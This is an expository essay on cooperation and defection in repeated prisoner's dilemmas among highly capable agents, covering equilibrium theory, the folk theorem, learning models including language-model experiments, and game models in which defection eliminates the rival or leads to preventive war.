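# Cooperation and Defection in Repeated Games among Highly Capable Agents

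## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and four meanings of winning

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists use the game to model situations in which self-interest leads people, firms or states to an outcome they would all rather avoid. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives the example of two industrial countries with trade barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but neither would gain by removing only its own. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, before it had a story about prisoners, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

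When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, so cooperating can benefit even someone wholly selfish. How widely this result holds depends a good deal on who is playing. Patient, skilled and powerful players might find it easier to keep a bargain, or easier to profit from breaking one. To decide which, we first have to distinguish at least four meanings of "winning" in the repeated game, because a player can win in one sense and not in another.

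### A single round

The game has four payoffs, which by convention carry the letters T, R, P and S. With the usual numbers, one player's points look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Both players can work this out, so they both defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

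The payoffs can be any numbers that satisfy T > R > P > S. Most writers also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

To follow the argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, and needs no theory about how the other thinks. So intelligence doesn't help, and two brilliant players end up with 1 point each just as surely as two dull ones.

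### Many rounds

In the repeated game, the same two players play this round, called the stage game, over and over, and each remembers what the other did. A strategy specifies a move after every possible history. Four strategies appear often in the literature. Always Defect defects in every round. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Always Cooperate cooperates in every round and is useful mainly for showing how other strategies can exploit it.

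The value of a plan that runs over many rounds depends on how much later rounds count. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. It can measure patience, so that a player with δ = 0.9 values a point next round at nine tenths of a point now. It can also be the probability that another round takes place. One point per round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … in total, which sums to 1/(1−δ). If δ is a probability, this sum is also the expected number of rounds, which is 2 when δ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

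The choice of reading makes little difference to the mathematics. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) studied whether people in a laboratory respond to patience and the chance of another round in the same way. The distinction matters here because the two quantities multiply. A player who is perfectly patient but has only a 40% chance of another round has a δ of 0.4, and more patience can't raise it. Unlike a player's patience, the chance of another round is part of the situation, and sometimes one of the players can change it.

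With δ = 0.9, the four strategies earn these totals against one another (each row shows what that strategy earns against the one at the head of the column):

| | Always Defect | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 10 | 14 | 14 | 50 |
| **Tit for tat** | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Grim trigger** | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

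Defection did best against every opponent in the single round, but no strategy does so in the repeated game. The opening move is enough to prove this, because a player has to make it before learning anything about the other. Against Always Defect, the best possible total is 10, which requires defecting in every round. Opening with cooperation loses a point, since nothing will induce the other to cooperate later. Against grim trigger, opening with defection earns 5 once and at most 1 per round after that, for a total of at most 14, while cooperating throughout earns 30. No opening move is right against both opponents, so no strategy is best against both. Axelrod proves the general proposition with the same pair of opponents.

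The proof holds only if players value future payoffs enough. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating forever yields 3/(1−δ), and defecting from the start yields 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating yields more exactly when δ is above one half. Below that, even the threat of permanent retaliation does not deter defection.

Cooperation therefore does not dominate, and once δ is high enough, neither does defection. How a player should act depends on the opponent, and the purpose of the scores determines what counts as doing well.

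### Four things "winning" can mean

A strategy can win the repeated prisoner's dilemma in four senses. It can be stable, so that nobody gains by abandoning it. It can score the most points against a varied field of opponents. It can spread as others copy successful strategies. Or it can eliminate its rivals or leave them far behind. Writers on cooperation switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page.

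**Stability.** The usual test is Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two tit-for-tat players pass at δ = 0.9, because neither can improve on 30. Two Always Defect players also pass, since a player who switches to tit for tat drops from 10 to 9. The folk theorem, a family of results about patient players, shows that many more equilibria are possible. Calling cooperation an equilibrium therefore means that it can last once established, but gives no reason to expect that players will reach it.

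**Scoring against a field.** In this sense, a strategy's success depends on which other strategies are in the field. By the totals above, tit for tat scores 16 points more than Always Defect does against a grim-trigger player, and 1 point less against a defector. In a field of only those two types, tit for tat has the higher average score if grim-trigger players make up more than one seventeenth of the field, or about 6%. Below that share, Always Defect scores higher.

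Tit for tat is famous for winning in this sense. It took first place in the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, in which every program played every other and the highest total score won. But it cannot outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects first and never defects more often than the other player. In a match of fixed length, it finishes five points behind if the other player defects in the last round and ties otherwise.

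Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the scores from the first tournament to rank its fifteen programs by matches won instead of points. Tit for tat, which had placed first with an average of 504 points per match, won no matches and came last. The program with the most wins, twelve, had finished eleventh on points. The two rankings were essentially unrelated.

**Spreading.** A strategy can also win by spreading through a population, either because players sometimes switch to a strategy that is earning more or because high scorers leave more offspring. The demanding test is evolutionary stability, which requires a strategy that nearly everyone uses to do strictly better than any rare newcomer. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) starts from the fact that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes this test. Many pass a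 weaker one, which allows newcomers to do equally well but not better.

A strategy can undermine tit for tat without earning more than it does. In a population where everybody plays tit for tat, everybody cooperates, so a newcomer who plays Always Cooperate earns the same 30 as everyone else, and such players can multiply by chance. With δ = 0.9, once they exceed four ninths of the population, a lone defector earns more than the cooperators around it, because it collects 50 from each unconditional cooperator it meets. Defection can then take over. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which compares this theory with computer simulations, describes populations that move from cooperation to defection and back again. In this sense no strategy wins permanently, though one may be common for a long time.

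**Eliminating or outgrowing rivals.** Winning in this sense depends on the gap between the players' scores. When tit for tat plays Always Defect, the defector gets 14 and tit for tat gets 9. Both scores are well below the 30 that two reciprocators each earn when they play each other. The defector's small lead would hardly matter in a tournament decided on points, but it eliminates tit for tat if the loser of each match has to leave. Always Defect can never lose a match, since it never cooperates while the other player defects. Hirshleifer and Martinez Coll (1988), in *What Strategies Can Support the Evolutionary Emergence of Cooperation?*, found that tit for tat's success is not robust when players compete in an elimination contest instead of a round robin.

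Whether a five-point deficit matters depends on how scores are combined across rounds. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, call a strategy invincible if its average score over endless rounds never falls below its opponent's. Always Defect qualifies, and so do tit for tat and grim trigger, because a single early loss has no effect on an average over endless rounds. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, show that with any discounting (δ below 1), a player who wants a guarantee of never scoring less than the opponent must never be the first to cooperate. Two such players therefore never start cooperating. The paper calls these strategies competitive and contrasts them with partner strategies, which never defect first and leave an opponent who refuses steady cooperation with less than the full reward. In populations that adapt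 by copying success, partner strategies do well and competitive strategies do badly.

The player who cannot be beaten is usually not the one who prospers. Axelrod advised players to ignore the other side's score, because comparing scores makes sense only for someone whose goal is to destroy the other player. He thought that goal was out of reach or too dangerous to pursue in most situations. This is an empirical claim, and it is much more likely to hold for US senators or shopkeepers than for a party capable of destroying the other player.

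### What "highly capable" can mean

The basic model leaves little room for power. Axelrod assumes that players cannot make enforceable threats or commitments, be sure what the other will do on a given move, eliminate the other player, leave the interaction, or change the other's payoffs. A sufficiently capable agent might be able to do several of these things. "Capability" in this literature therefore covers several abilities, which need not all affect cooperation in the same direction.

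Greater patience raises δ, which strengthens the threat of retaliation. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ.

Better memory and prediction are harder to judge. A player who remembers more can tell a reciprocator from a defector, and also from an unconditional cooperator, who can be exploited. In Axelrod's tournaments, the programs that drew elaborate inferences about their opponents did poorly, partly because they assumed the other player would not react to them. The fault seems to lie with those programs more than with cleverness in general, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a neural network trained on a large library of strategies would have beaten tit for tat in either tournament.

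Foresight can destroy cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Their choices in the round before then cannot affect the last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Simple machines with too few internal states to recognise the final round cannot reason this way, so cooperation may survive among them as an equilibrium. An uncertain ending does not fully remove the problem. If the chance of continuing is going to shrink, players who can calculate when it becomes too small to deter defection can reason backward from that point.

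Fewer errors help reciprocators sustain cooperation. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the pair alternate retaliation and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the cycle. But in a cooperative population that makes no errors, reciprocators never have reason to retaliate, so they cannot outscore the unconditional cooperators who make the population vulnerable to defectors.

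Hilbe and colleagues note that binding commitments made in advance can support cooperation even in a single round. The ability to make them would also let a player bind itself to a lopsided demand, leaving the other player to accept it or end up worse off.

The power to change the rules or remove a rival is the hardest of these to fit into the model, because it alters the game that δ and the four payoffs describe. The calculation that favoured cooperation with a grim-trigger player by 30 to 14 assumes that the betrayed player can still defect in the second round. A player who can prevent that has to compare different payoffs, and the more patient that player is, the more the payoffs after the rival is gone matter.

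## Equilibrium theory: what patience makes possible and what it leaves open

Suppose first that neither player can remove the other or change the payoffs, so that a betrayed player can always defect in the next round. Whether cooperation can last then depends on how much the players value future payoffs and on how a betrayed player will respond.

### How patient the players must be

With the usual payoffs, steady cooperation with a grim-trigger player is worthwhile once δ reaches one half. For any payoffs, the same comparison, of R/(1−δ) for cooperating with T + δP/(1−δ) for defecting, gives the threshold

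δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss per later round. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in every round, so the comparison between gain and loss never changes.

Tit for tat is a milder threat, because a defector can win back its cooperation by cooperating once. A player can therefore defect, cooperate for the sucker's payoff while tit for tat retaliates, and then defect again. Alternating earns (T + δS)/(1−δ²), and steady cooperation does at least as well only when δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3. At δ = 0.6, a player facing tit for tat earns 7.5 points by always cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting and about 7.8 by alternating.

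When δ is above 2/3, two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium, but their threats to retaliate are not fully credible. If one of them defects at δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat requires the victim to retaliate, which starts a cycle of alternating defections and earns the victim about 26 points from then on. Ignoring the defection would restore cooperation at once and earn the victim 30. A victim who works this out will forgive, so a player who foresees this can defect without expecting punishment.

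Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each threat would still be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. Grim trigger qualifies once δ reaches one half, because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too. But after a defection, both players would gain by agreeing to forget it and start again. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such an agreement, which might tempt players who are good at negotiating.

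### The folk theorem

Steady cooperation is only one of the outcomes that such threats can support. Game theorists in the 1950s knew there were a great many others, and they called this result the folk theorem because nobody had published it. A pair of average payoffs per round, one for each player, is feasible if some mixture of the game's four outcomes produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that guarantee is P, or 1 point, since a player who always defects never earns less. According to the folk theorem, any feasible pair that gives both players more than their guarantee is the result of some equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

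James Friedman published a simple proof for many cases in 1971. The players follow an agreed pattern of moves until someone departs from it, then play the single-round equilibrium forever. A player who departs makes a limited gain once but loses in every later round, so for patient enough players the loss outweighs the gain. The argument covers every outcome that both players prefer to the single-round equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the whole range.

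In other games the harshest punishment leaves the victim worse off than the single-round equilibrium would. Sometimes the punisher is worse off too, and then needs a reason to carry it out. Threatening reluctant punishers with longer and longer punishments can fail, because players who discount the future hardly care about the distant rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) solved this problem for two players in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. After any departure, each player holds the other to the minimum payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed pattern. If either departs during the punishment, the punishment starts again. Completing it is the quickest way back to good payoffs, so neither player gains by departing from it.

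In the prisoner's dilemma, patient players can therefore be much more forgiving than grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, a defector gains 2 points at once. Two rounds of mutual defection would then take away 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 points, which is enough to deter the defection, while one round would take away only 1.8. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra step in which those who carried out a punishment later receive a reward. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player example in which everyone always receives the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers separately and the theorem fails.

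Some of the possible outcomes are very unequal. Suppose player A defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones, player B always cooperates, and any other move by either leads to permanent defection. At δ = 0.9, A earns about 40.5 points in total and B about 14.2, whereas full cooperation would give each of them 30. B accepts this because defecting from the start would earn it only 10. If δ falls below about 0.84, the arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, since B then does better to defect in a round when A cooperates. So patience can also help one player exploit the other, because an exploited player who values future rounds more has more to lose by defecting.

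Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes the economist Jean Tirole's description of the multiplicity of equilibria as "an embarrassment of riches". Because the theory allows steady cooperation, steady defection and nearly everything in between, it predicts very little about what patient players will do.

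### How much doubt cooperation can survive

One common way to choose among equilibria is to assume that the players will settle on one where no other equilibrium would make both better off. Tirole suggested this for firms that collude on prices. This assumption leaves out the risk of cooperating first, since the player who does so loses if the other defects.

To measure that risk, Dal Bó and Fréchette put every prisoner's dilemma on a common scale by subtracting P from each payoff and dividing by R − P. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 and mutual defection 0. The other payoffs depend on g, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. For the usual payoffs, g = 1 and ℓ = 1/2. The grim-trigger threshold becomes g/(1+g), which is still one half. It doesn't include ℓ because it is calculated on the assumption that the other player will cooperate.

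Now let a player believe that the other is using grim trigger with probability p and Always Defect otherwise. Grim trigger earns 1/(1−δ) if the other also uses it, and loses ℓ once if the other is a defector. Always Defect earns 1 + g once against grim trigger, and nothing against a defector. Setting the two expected totals equal and solving for p gives

p = (1−δ)ℓ / [1 − (1−δ)(1+g−ℓ)]

Always Defect is a better choice than grim trigger only below this value, which is the size of Always Defect's basin of attraction. At δ = 0.75 it is 0.125/0.625, or 0.20. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.05/0.85, or about 0.06, so cooperating is worthwhile for a player who sees just over a 6% chance that the other will reciprocate. If δ is below g/(1+g), cooperation is not an equilibrium, and Dal Bó and Fréchette set the basin at 1.

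John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had earlier proposed a simpler test for choosing between equilibria. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the best choice for someone who gives even odds to the other player's two options. Setting p to one half in the formula above gives the condition for grim trigger:

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a defector should cooperate only if the discount factor is at least 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but this player should defect.

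| δ | Basin of Always Defect | Status of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Only just an equilibrium |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | Only just risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | Risk dominant |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | Risk dominant |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | Risk dominant |

For powerful players, the effect of ℓ may matter most. Lowering the sucker's payoff from 0 to −15 raises ℓ from 1/2 to 8. Cooperation is still an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 upward, but it is risk dominant only from 0.9, and at δ = 0.75 a player needs to be at least 80% sure that the other will cooperate. As ℓ grows without limit, this threshold approaches 100% at any fixed δ. Two very patient players who could each do the other enormous harm in a single round may therefore both defect, though both would prefer the cooperative equilibrium. This also assumes that the victim can retaliate, which is false if a defection ends the game.

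Large temptations have a similar effect. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if g is no more than δ/(1−δ), which is 9 at δ = 0.9. A player who at some point can gain an extra hundred times what cooperation yields in a round will resist only if δ is above 0.99.

The basin of attraction of always defect is a rough measure, since it considers only two of infinitely many strategies, always defect and grim trigger. Replacing grim trigger with tit for tat changes nothing, because the two earn the same payoffs in these pairings. People in laboratory experiments do cooperate more when the basin is small. But the formula gives only the belief a player would need in order to cooperate, and the model doesn't determine what the player will actually believe.

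### A known last round

In an endless game, doubt about the other player makes cooperation harder. In a game with a known end, it can rescue cooperation.

Players who reason backward from the last round defect from the start, whether the game has ten rounds or a million. This backward induction relies on the strong assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Each must be rational, know that the other is, know that the other knows it, and so on.

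*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) slightly relaxes the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. In its two-player game, Column thinks there is a small probability, ε, that Row can only play tit for tat. Row is in fact an ordinary calculating player, but knows about Column's doubt.

If Row ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, Column learns that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, and both defect for the rest of the game. As long as Row keeps imitating tit for tat, Column has a reason to cooperate. With n rounds left, Column can cooperate until Row defects. This risks losing ℓ once but brings 1 per round if Row really is a tit-for-tat player, so it is worth at least εn − ℓ, which is large when n is large. Row can foresee that Column has this reason to cooperate, and dropping the imitation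 would gain Row at most 1 + g, once, while keeping it up preserves some of the gains from cooperation over all the remaining rounds.

With the usual payoffs, the proof implies that Row plays exactly like tit for tat while more than 2 + 6/ε rounds remain. This threshold is 602 rounds when the doubt ε is 1% and 62 when it is 10%. It doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds with a 1% doubt, Row imitates tit for tat for roughly the first 9,400. Column may still defect occasionally, but the total number of rounds with any defection has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the game's length either. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer. In a game of 100 rounds with a 1% doubt, however, the bounds don't guarantee any cooperation.

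Cooperation is possible even when Column knows that Row is a calculating player, if Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still imitates tit for tat, and Column plays along because exposing the pretence would end a profitable arrangement. Agents who understand each other better can therefore still cooperate in this way. But if they understand each other so well that Row's nature becomes common knowledge, the backward argument applies again.

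Cooperation also depends on what the players suspect. Column's suspicion that the other player might be playing tit for tat helps sustain it, but other suspicions may not. Fudenberg and Maskin show that by choosing what the irrational type would do, they can support almost any outcome of the endless game, including poor ones, in a long enough finite game, however small the probability of that type. Kreps and colleagues also tried a different doubt, in which each player suspects that the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. Long cooperation is then possible, but so are equilibria without it, and if only one player has the doubt, both defect throughout.

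Uncertainty about the length of the game has much the same effect as uncertainty about the opponent. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible but, as in the folk theorem, it also makes nearly every other outcome possible.

### Moves that players cannot observe

So far each player has seen exactly what the other did. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel in which each firm holds back production to keep the price high, but can see only the market price and not how much the others produce. A low price may therefore mean that a firm has cheated, or only that demand was weak.

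The firms can sustain the cartel by agreeing on a trigger price. They hold back production while the price stays above it. If the price falls below it, they all compete for several periods and then return to cooperation. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war punishes firms that did nothing wrong. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they still have to go through with the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

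The prisoner's dilemma can show how much this lowers payoffs. Suppose the usual payoffs are averages and the players see only a price, which is low 10% of the time when both cooperate and 60% of the time when one defects. Each low price triggers a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, the punishment must last at least four rounds to deter cheating. With four rounds, each player earns about 25 points in total, compared with 30 from uninterrupted cooperation, though neither ever cheats. Grim trigger would also deter cheating, but the first unlucky price would end cooperation for good, and each player would earn only about 20.5. Forgiveness was optional when players could see each other's moves, but here it raises each player's total by nearly 5 points.

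More patience doesn't always solve the problem. If bad luck alone produced a low price in 30% of rounds instead of 10%, no punishment of this kind would work at any δ. The difficulty is that players can't tell from the price who cheated, so the punishment has to fall on both. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes a version of the folk theorem for imperfect observation, which Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994. It requires signals that distinguish one player's defection from another's. With such signals, players can respond to suspicion by shifting future gains from the suspect to the others instead of destroying them. The signals can be very noisy, but noisier signals require more patience.

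The number of players also matters when they can't see every move. If they can, Wolitzky points out, a threat to return to the single-round equilibrium requires the same patience whatever the size of the group. But when a large group sees only one overall measure, such as a market price or the pollution in a lake, each member affects it so little that nobody has much reason to cooperate. Cooperation then needs either much more patience or more information about each member. Punishing the whole group for a bad result works even less well, because the patience it requires rises almost exponentially with the number of members.

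Observing what others do can therefore achieve things that patience cannot. In the two-player example, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 would not show which player had cheated, but a reliable way to check would remove the need for price wars.

### Whether good learners end up cooperating

Equilibrium theory usually assumes that players already know each other's strategies, but capable agents might instead learn them. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under certain conditions, players who learn this way approach a Nash equilibrium. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's whole strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays the best reply to its current beliefs. The beliefs must also contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they never give zero probability to something that can actually happen. The players' forecasts then become accurate, and players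 who make best replies to accurate forecasts are playing as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, recounts the dispute that followed. John Nachbar showed that the conditions can contradict each other. If players must be able to learn a wide enough range of strategies and also reply perfectly after every possible history, their best replies may fall outside the range their opponents can learn. Thomas Norman answered in 2022 that players need to predict and reply well only along the path the game actually takes. This restores the result for many games, including the prisoner's dilemma, but not all.

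Accurate forecasts along that path do not guarantee cooperation. Suppose two players both open with defection and afterwards copy the other's last move. Each believes the other is almost certainly an unconditional defector, and assigns only a 3% chance to the other being a reciprocator. At δ = 0.9, a player could gain at most 17 points by discovering that the other reciprocates, and 3% of that is about half a point. Finding out requires cooperating once, which loses a full point if the other is a defector. Neither player tries it, so both defect forever, every forecast of the next move comes true, and nothing corrects their mistake. Greater patience would help, since at δ = 0.99 the possible gain is 197 points and the test is easily worth making.

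Kang extends the theory to language models, which do not reliably choose the best reply to their beliefs. In his model, an agent randomly draws one guess about its opponent's strategy, weighted by how likely it thinks each guess is, and plays the best reply to that guess. This can be a poor choice while the agent is unsure, but the loss shrinks toward zero as evidence builds up and the guesses agree. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, with probability 1.

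His strongest assumption is that each agent works from a finite list of possible strategies that includes the opponent's real one. When the opponent is also learning, its real strategy is its entire method of learning and responding, so the list must contain that. The evidence must also rule out every wrong entry that would call for a different reply. These conditions are plausible for a short list of simple rules but much harder to believe of two sophisticated agents from different developers. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the learning would take.

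Kang also proves that more short-sighted agents, which predict only the opponent's next move and choose the best reply for that round, approach an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, so agents that predict well but ignore future rounds reliably do worse than if both had cooperated.

He tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, playing against copies of itself. One version chose its moves directly, with its reasoning switched off. Another predicted the opponent's next move and then replied. The full version picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a simulation then compared possible long-term replies. Each version played 20 games of at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of each further round after that. Near round 200, all three versions scored 100% in the prisoner's dilemma for play consistent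 with some equilibrium, a measure that counts mutual defection as a success.

In a second experiment, Kang described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it. The full version now cooperated 99.5% of the time near round 200, while the two simpler versions never reached mutual cooperation. When the agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the full version's cooperation rate fell to 72.7%. The gap between the methods is good evidence that planning ahead helps an agent carry out a cooperative strategy, but much weaker evidence that such agents would choose one unprompted, because the prompt gave the model a reason to expect cooperation. By the basin formula, with Kang's payoffs and a 75% chance of continuing, a player without such a prompt would need to be about 42% confident that the other is a reciprocator before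 cooperation is worthwhile.

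## Models in which a defection changes or ends the game

The threats that sustain cooperation in the standard model depend on the victim's ability to carry them out. A player that no longer exists, or has lost the means to act, can't retaliate.

### When the victim may not survive

Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones, but defecting against a cooperator eliminates the cooperator with probability q. If the elimination succeeds, the defector earns 5 points a round forever. If it fails, both players defect forever. A player who is already defecting is on guard and cannot be eliminated.

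Steady cooperation still earns 3/(1−δ). A defector earns 5 in the first round and then 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4q in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile only if

δ(1−q) ≥ 1/2

When q is zero, this is the ordinary grim-trigger threshold. A chance q of elimination has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from δ to δ(1−q). If q is one half or more, no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. At q = 0.6, defecting earns 35.6 points against 30 for cooperating when δ is 0.9, and 341.6 against 300 when δ is 0.99, so a more patient player gains more from attacking.

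Elimination also makes it riskier to cooperate when unsure of the other player's strategy, because a player who cooperates with a defector may lose the payoffs from every later round as well as the current one. If x = δ(1−q), a player choosing between grim trigger and Always Defect should cooperate only if the other player uses grim trigger with probability at least (1−x)/(3x−1).

| Chance of elimination (q) | Lowest δ at which cooperation can last | Confidence needed at δ = 0.9 | Confidence needed at δ = 0.99 |
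|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 32% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 74% | 52% |
| 0.5 or more | None | Cooperation never pays | Cooperation never pays |

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes an extreme case in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Fearon concludes that repetition cannot make them cooperate, however much future rounds matter to them, because the victim of a defection may be dead by the next round. In the illustration above, this is true only when a surprise attack succeeds at least half the time. If it succeeds less often, patient gunslingers could still deter each other.

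The incentive to cooperate depends on the defector's later payoffs as well as the odds. Let V be a defector's average payoff per round after the first. In the standard game, V is 1 because the victim retaliates forever. Cooperation is worthwhile if V is below 3 and δ is at least 2/(5−V). If a defector can raise V to 3 or more, by removing the victim or by other means, it gains immediately and loses nothing later, so no discount factor makes cooperation worthwhile.

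### Why a longer future can favour war

In the elimination example, an impatient player has reason to defect, as a patient one does. But if a war brings losses now and gains later, only a patient player would start it.

Suppose two armed rivals divide 6 points equally each round, and each spends 1 of its 3 points on arms, leaving 2. Either can start a war, which each side has an even chance of winning. Both get nothing in the round when war starts. From the next round on, the winner gets all 6 points each round and needs no arms, while the loser gets nothing.

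Peace is worth 2/(1−δ) to each side and war is worth 3δ/(1−δ), so war is worth more when δ exceeds 2/3. At δ = 0.5, peace is worth 4 points and war 3. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 20 and war 27.

Neither side can prevent the war by transferring points to the other. At δ = 0.9, the two sides together expect 54 points from war and only 40 from armed peace, so no division of the 40 would satisfy both. Disarmament would give each side 30 points, for a total of 60. But a player who secretly spent 1 point on arms and was certain to beat a disarmed rival would expect 53 points, and the loser could not retaliate.

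In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modelled conflict over two periods. They found that rivals waste more when they value the future more, when they start with more resources, when resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. Because their model did not distinguish open war from a settlement reached under the threat of war, it could explain why patient rivals spend more on arms, but not why they would fight when they could settle.

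Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas added that choice in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000). Their model also has a finite number of periods, and both sides know everything relevant about each other. Settling avoids the immediate losses from war, but winning a war now makes a side stronger later, and the advantage compounds. War can then be an equilibrium even though neither side has misjudged the other.

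McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, let the rivalry continue indefinitely. They make two main assumptions: the sides cannot sign enforceable long-term agreements to limit arms, and war changes their future strength in a way that settlement does not. In each round, both sides buy arms, and one may then offer the other a payment to keep the peace. War destroys part of that round's prize and removes the loser for good. If E is the two sides' combined spending on arms per round and D is the value that war would destroy, they can settle only when

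δE/(1−δ) ≤ D

The left-hand side is the present value of the future arms spending that a war would make unnecessary. It grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so for any fixed D, sufficiently patient rivals fight. With the numbers above, E is 2 and D is 6, so the threshold is 3/4. This is higher than 2/3 because in this model both sides also pay for arms in the round when they fight.

*Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (2005), an earlier version by the same economists, lets each side choose how much to arm. War is more likely in this model when arms are cheap, when fighting destroys little and when an advantage in arms is more likely to decide the outcome. A side preparing for war spends as much on arms at the start as the present value of all its arms spending in a lasting armed peace. War saves on arms later but requires this large initial spending, so it looks most attractive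 to rivals who have already paid for their weapons.

This is consistent with the folk theorem. McBride and Skaperdas look only for equilibria in which players respond to the current situation and not to past behaviour, which rules out strategies such as grim trigger. They accept that a disarmed peace based on threats may exist alongside the war equilibrium at some discount factors, but they doubt it because an eliminated loser cannot punish the winner. They add that cooperative strategies are often complicated and that players may be tempted to renegotiate the punishments. In a laboratory version of the game, their subjects chose conflict more often when further rounds were likely.

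The argument depends heavily on victory ending the need for arms. If other rivals remain, the winner must keep paying for defence, and war saves much less money. A contest between the last two powers is more dangerous in this respect than a contest among many.

### Rising powers and broken promises

Patient rivals can also fight when arms cost nothing, if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose that A and B divide 1 point a round at δ = 0.9, so all rounds together are worth 10 points. Each side loses 2 points in a war, and the winner gets every point from then on. A has a 30% chance of winning a war now, but a 70% chance from the next round onward.

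If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 points, and A expects 1. Both would prefer a split in which A gets 40% of every round and B gets 60%, which is worth 4 points to A and 6 to B. But A will not keep to this split. Once A is stronger, B can expect only 1 point from fighting, so A can demand 90% of every round and B will accept. Even if A gives B everything in the first round, B expects only 1.9 points from peace, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

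This is Fearon's account of preventive war. With p₁ as the rising side's present chance of victory, p₂ as its later chance and c as the declining side's cost of war, war follows when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)²

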